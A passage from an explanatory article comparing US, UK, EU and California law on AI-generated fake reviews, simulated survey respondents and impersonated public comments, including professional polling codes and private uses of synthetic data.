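The Commission found that the complaint fitted none of these. Rytr's tool could help an honest customer draft a review, and the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review made with it. Ferguson had argued that makers of pencils, printers and word processors would also be liable under the same theory.

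The lack of a single published fake review seriously weakened the case. But the comparison with pencils is less convincing, because a pencil doesn't supply the details of an experience its owner never had. Someone who generates thousands of reviews is also unlikely to be drafting honest ones, although the volume alone doesn't show what happened to the reviews.

Even after the decision, a vendor of synthetic respondents that knows its client will post the comments as customer reviews could still be liable for the client's deception. The order dealt only with the FTC Act's general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, because the complaint came before the review rule took full effect, so it leaves open when a company that offers an AI tool "creates" or "sells" a fake review under that rule.

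### How UK and EU law compare

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025. It defines them as reviews presented as reflecting a person's genuine experience when they don't. The EU added its ban on fake reviews to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and member states have had to apply it since May 2022.

| | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
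| Main ban | Creating, selling or buying fake reviews | Submitting or commissioning fake reviews | Submitting or commissioning false reviews to promote products |
| Sites that publish reviews | Exempt if they only host them | Must take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes | Must take reasonable steps to check before saying reviews come from real buyers |
| Suppliers | Liable for creating or selling fakes | Liable for offering services that produce or facilitate fakes | Depends on the supplier's role |
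| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per violation | 10% of worldwide turnover, or £300,000 if higher | Set nationally, but at least 4% of turnover in the affected countries for some cross-border cases |

The British law is stricter about suppliers because it expressly covers services that facilitate fake reviews. A tool like Rytr's might be at greater risk there, though a regulator would still have to show that the company offered it to facilitate fake reviews or that it did facilitate them. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can also decide a case and impose a fine without going to court first.

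The UK ban on fake reviews also covers information derived from reviews, such as star ratings and rankings. If an agency posts 200 generated reviews of a toothpaste, a shop that displays the resulting 4.8-star average could be responsible for the misleading average as well as the reviews. Neither the UK nor the EU ban would stop a vendor from selling the same 200 comments to the toothpaste firm as a labelled simulation, because nobody would be presenting them as consumer reviews.

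### Survey claims without respondents

General advertising law covers much of what the rules on reviews do not. In the United States, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it. If the advertisement mentions a particular kind of evidence, such as by saying "clinically proven", the advertiser must have that evidence. The FTC's case against TruHeight included a claim of this sort.

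An advertisement that reports what "customers say" implies that real customers said it. If a firm bases a 62% figure on 5,000 simulated answers and no real ones, it doesn't have the evidence it advertises, even if a later survey of real shoppers also finds 62%. Reporting a 1.4-point margin of error makes the claim more misleading, because it suggests that the firm surveyed a sample of people.

A result labeled as simulated can still mislead. "In our simulation, 62% of shoppers would buy it" is literally true, but many readers would take it as evidence about real shoppers, and the firm needs a reasonable basis for that implied claim too. In the earlier example with 39 old toothpastes, a simulated 62% meant that a human survey would probably find between 42% and 64%. Because that range includes values below 50%, it can't support a claim that most shoppers would buy the product.

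Invented quotations are easier to judge. Under the FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), an advertisement that presents people as actual consumers should use actual consumers or clearly disclose that the people shown are not. The guides explain how the FTC applies the law and carry no penalties of their own. Britain's advertising code requires marketers to hold evidence that a testimonial is genuine and contact details for the person who gave it, which do not exist for a synthetic respondent.

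Others besides the FTC might ask for the records. Competitors can sue over false advertising in federal court or complain to the National Advertising Division, an industry body that cannot impose fines but can refer cases to the FTC. National Law Review reports that the division has heard challenges over reviews and that consumers have brought class actions in Florida, California and Illinois.

### What the EU AI Act requires of generated text

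One of the two duties concerning text in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of text-generating systems to mark the output in a machine-readable way so that software can detect it as artificial. This duty applies to the company that provides the system, not to a firm that uses it, and has exceptions for ordinary editing help.

Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

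The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market until February 2027 to start marking their output, so a firm using an older model will need to check which date applies. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the higher of the two is the limit for a large company.

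The disclosure duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act do little about simulated surveys. A provider can mark 5,000 generated comments as AI output, but the mark is lost when software summarizes them as a percentage, such as "62%". A press officer can also write a release about simulated opinion without using AI. Heartland Forward's maternal health figures would have raised this problem in Europe, because they misled readers about who had answered the questions, and Article 50 deals with whether AI wrote the text.

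The marking might help a shopping site filter out fake reviews if it survives copying and light editing. But the duty to disclose would rarely apply to them, since a review of a product like toothpaste doesn't normally inform the public about a matter of public interest.

### California's law on public comments

California already had a law against bots that mislead people about their artificial identity. It covers only attempts to sell something or influence a vote in an election, so it doesn't apply to a campaign to influence an air board's vote. State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 after the disputed emails sent through CiviClick.

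The governor signed SB 1159 on 30 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), contains no urgency clause, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027. Its main prohibition, in section 8319 of the Government Code, is on knowingly using AI to pretend that a human being has dealt with a public agency, for example by speaking at a meeting or sending in a comment.

The provision covers invented people and real people whose names are used without permission. It applies only to someone who used AI and knew that the senders were invented or had not agreed. A consultant whose staff typed 20,000 forged emails by hand would not violate it, nor would one who honestly believed that every sender had agreed.

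The law also states that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under seven state laws on records, meetings, regulations and the environment. People may still use AI for their own engagement with an agency if the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with what an ordinary person would do. For example, a resident can ask a chatbot to write a letter about gas heaters, but having it send 500 may exceed that limit.

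In *SB 1159* (2026), its analysis of the bill before a June hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledges that the bill's effect was "not entirely clear" because no agency was treating AI systems as people. The committee added the ban on false representation and the protection for personal use. Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy pointed out that people may comment at local meetings under an alias, so an agency trying to find out who is human might invade their privacy. The First Amendment Coalition worried that an agency could ignore a real person's request by declaring it came from an AI.

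Their concern is reasonable, because the law gives agencies little help in telling the difference. Agencies may use the detection tools that another California law requires AI companies to provide, but the committee describes those tools as covering images, audio and video, and the disputed comments were text.

Section 8319 sets no penalty of its own, but violators may face one under California's unfair competition law, which lets the attorney general and district attorneys seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice. They would need to prove each violation, which would be hard if most of the named senders never replied.

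### Identity and fraud laws

SB 1159 won't apply to emails sent in 2025, so prosecutors investigating those would have to rely on older laws. They have several possible charges, each with a limit:

- **Online impersonation.** California makes it a crime to impersonate a real person online convincingly and without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. Prosecutors would have to prove that purpose.
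- **Identity theft.** This covers using someone's personal information for an unlawful purpose. From 2027, SB 1159 may make the unlawful purpose easier to show.
- **Unfair competition.** This could apply to a paid campaign that misled officials or used people's names without consent.
- **Federal wire fraud.** This requires a scheme to obtain money or property. The US Supreme Court decided in *Kelly v. United States* (2020) that a scheme to change a regulatory decision did not meet that test.

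The federal false-statements law could apply to fake comments sent to a federal agency, but ordinarily not to those sent to a regional air board. Impersonation and identity theft laws require a real victim, so before SB 1159 they offered little protection against comments attributed to invented people.

### Professional standards

Lying about who answered an opinion poll may not break any law if nobody is selling anything, and the main rules then come from professional bodies. In its August 2026 statement on the invented polls from Median Strategies, AAPOR wrote that legitimate polls "are based on responses from the public". By that definition, a fully simulated survey isn't a legitimate poll even if the publisher discloses the method. AAPOR also urged journalists to ask about methods, especially when results are new or unexpected.

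AAPOR's code of ethics requires researchers to disclose, among other things:

- who paid for the research and who conducted it
- the exact wording of the questions
- the population studied, and how the researchers recruited the sample
- the dates and method of data collection
- the sample size, weighting and precision
- the limits of the design

A pollster that simulated its respondents could not answer these questions honestly without revealing the simulation, because it would have no recruitment to describe. The code binds AAPOR's members, and the association can publicly criticise those who break it, but it can't fine anyone. An anonymous firm such as Median also has little professional standing to lose.

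The international code of the International Chamber of Commerce and Esomar covers market research more directly, including work that the public never sees. It requires researchers to be honest about how they collected and analysed data, and its 2025 revision addresses AI and synthetic data. Under these principles, a member that sells simulated shoppers should tell the client that they are simulated. Esomar can reprimand, suspend or expel a member. It also publishes questions for buyers to ask suppliers, such as what data a system uses and how they have tested it, but suppliers don't have to answer.

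The British Polling Council requires members to publish their question wording, sampling method and full tables after a client releases a poll. The Council checks disclosure but doesn't judge the method's quality, so a member could satisfy much of the rule by openly describing a poor simulation. Its strongest sanction is expulsion. Membership is voluntary, as it is with AAPOR and Esomar, so these bodies have the least power over companies that choose not to join.

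### Undisclosed simulation in private

A vendor could sell a toothpaste firm "insights from 1,000 consumers" without disclosing that a model generated all the responses. The rules on fake feedback wouldn't apply, because no review appears on a website and no advertisement reaches a shopper. If the vendor isn't a member of Esomar or a similar body, no professional code would apply either.

The firm still has some protection, because ordinary law forbids lying to a business customer. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over allegations that they had deceived customers about "Active Listening", an AI-powered marketing service. A vendor that lied about interviewing people could face a similar case, or a claim for misrepresentation or breach of contract. But the customer must first discover the lie, and a vendor that used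 a vague word such as "consumers" or "audience" could argue that it never promised real people.

The law offers even less protection when the firm runs the simulation itself. An analyst who writes "62% of shoppers" on an internal slide may mislead the managers who decide whether to launch the toothpaste, but no consumer protection agency has an obvious reason to act. Securities law could apply if the figure reaches investors and matters to their decision. If it stays inside the firm, any penalty is up to the employer.

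A firm can deal with much of this by contractually requiring suppliers to identify every simulated answer and let an auditor check their records. Labelling simulated figures on internal slides would take almost no effort, because the analyst knows where the numbers came from.
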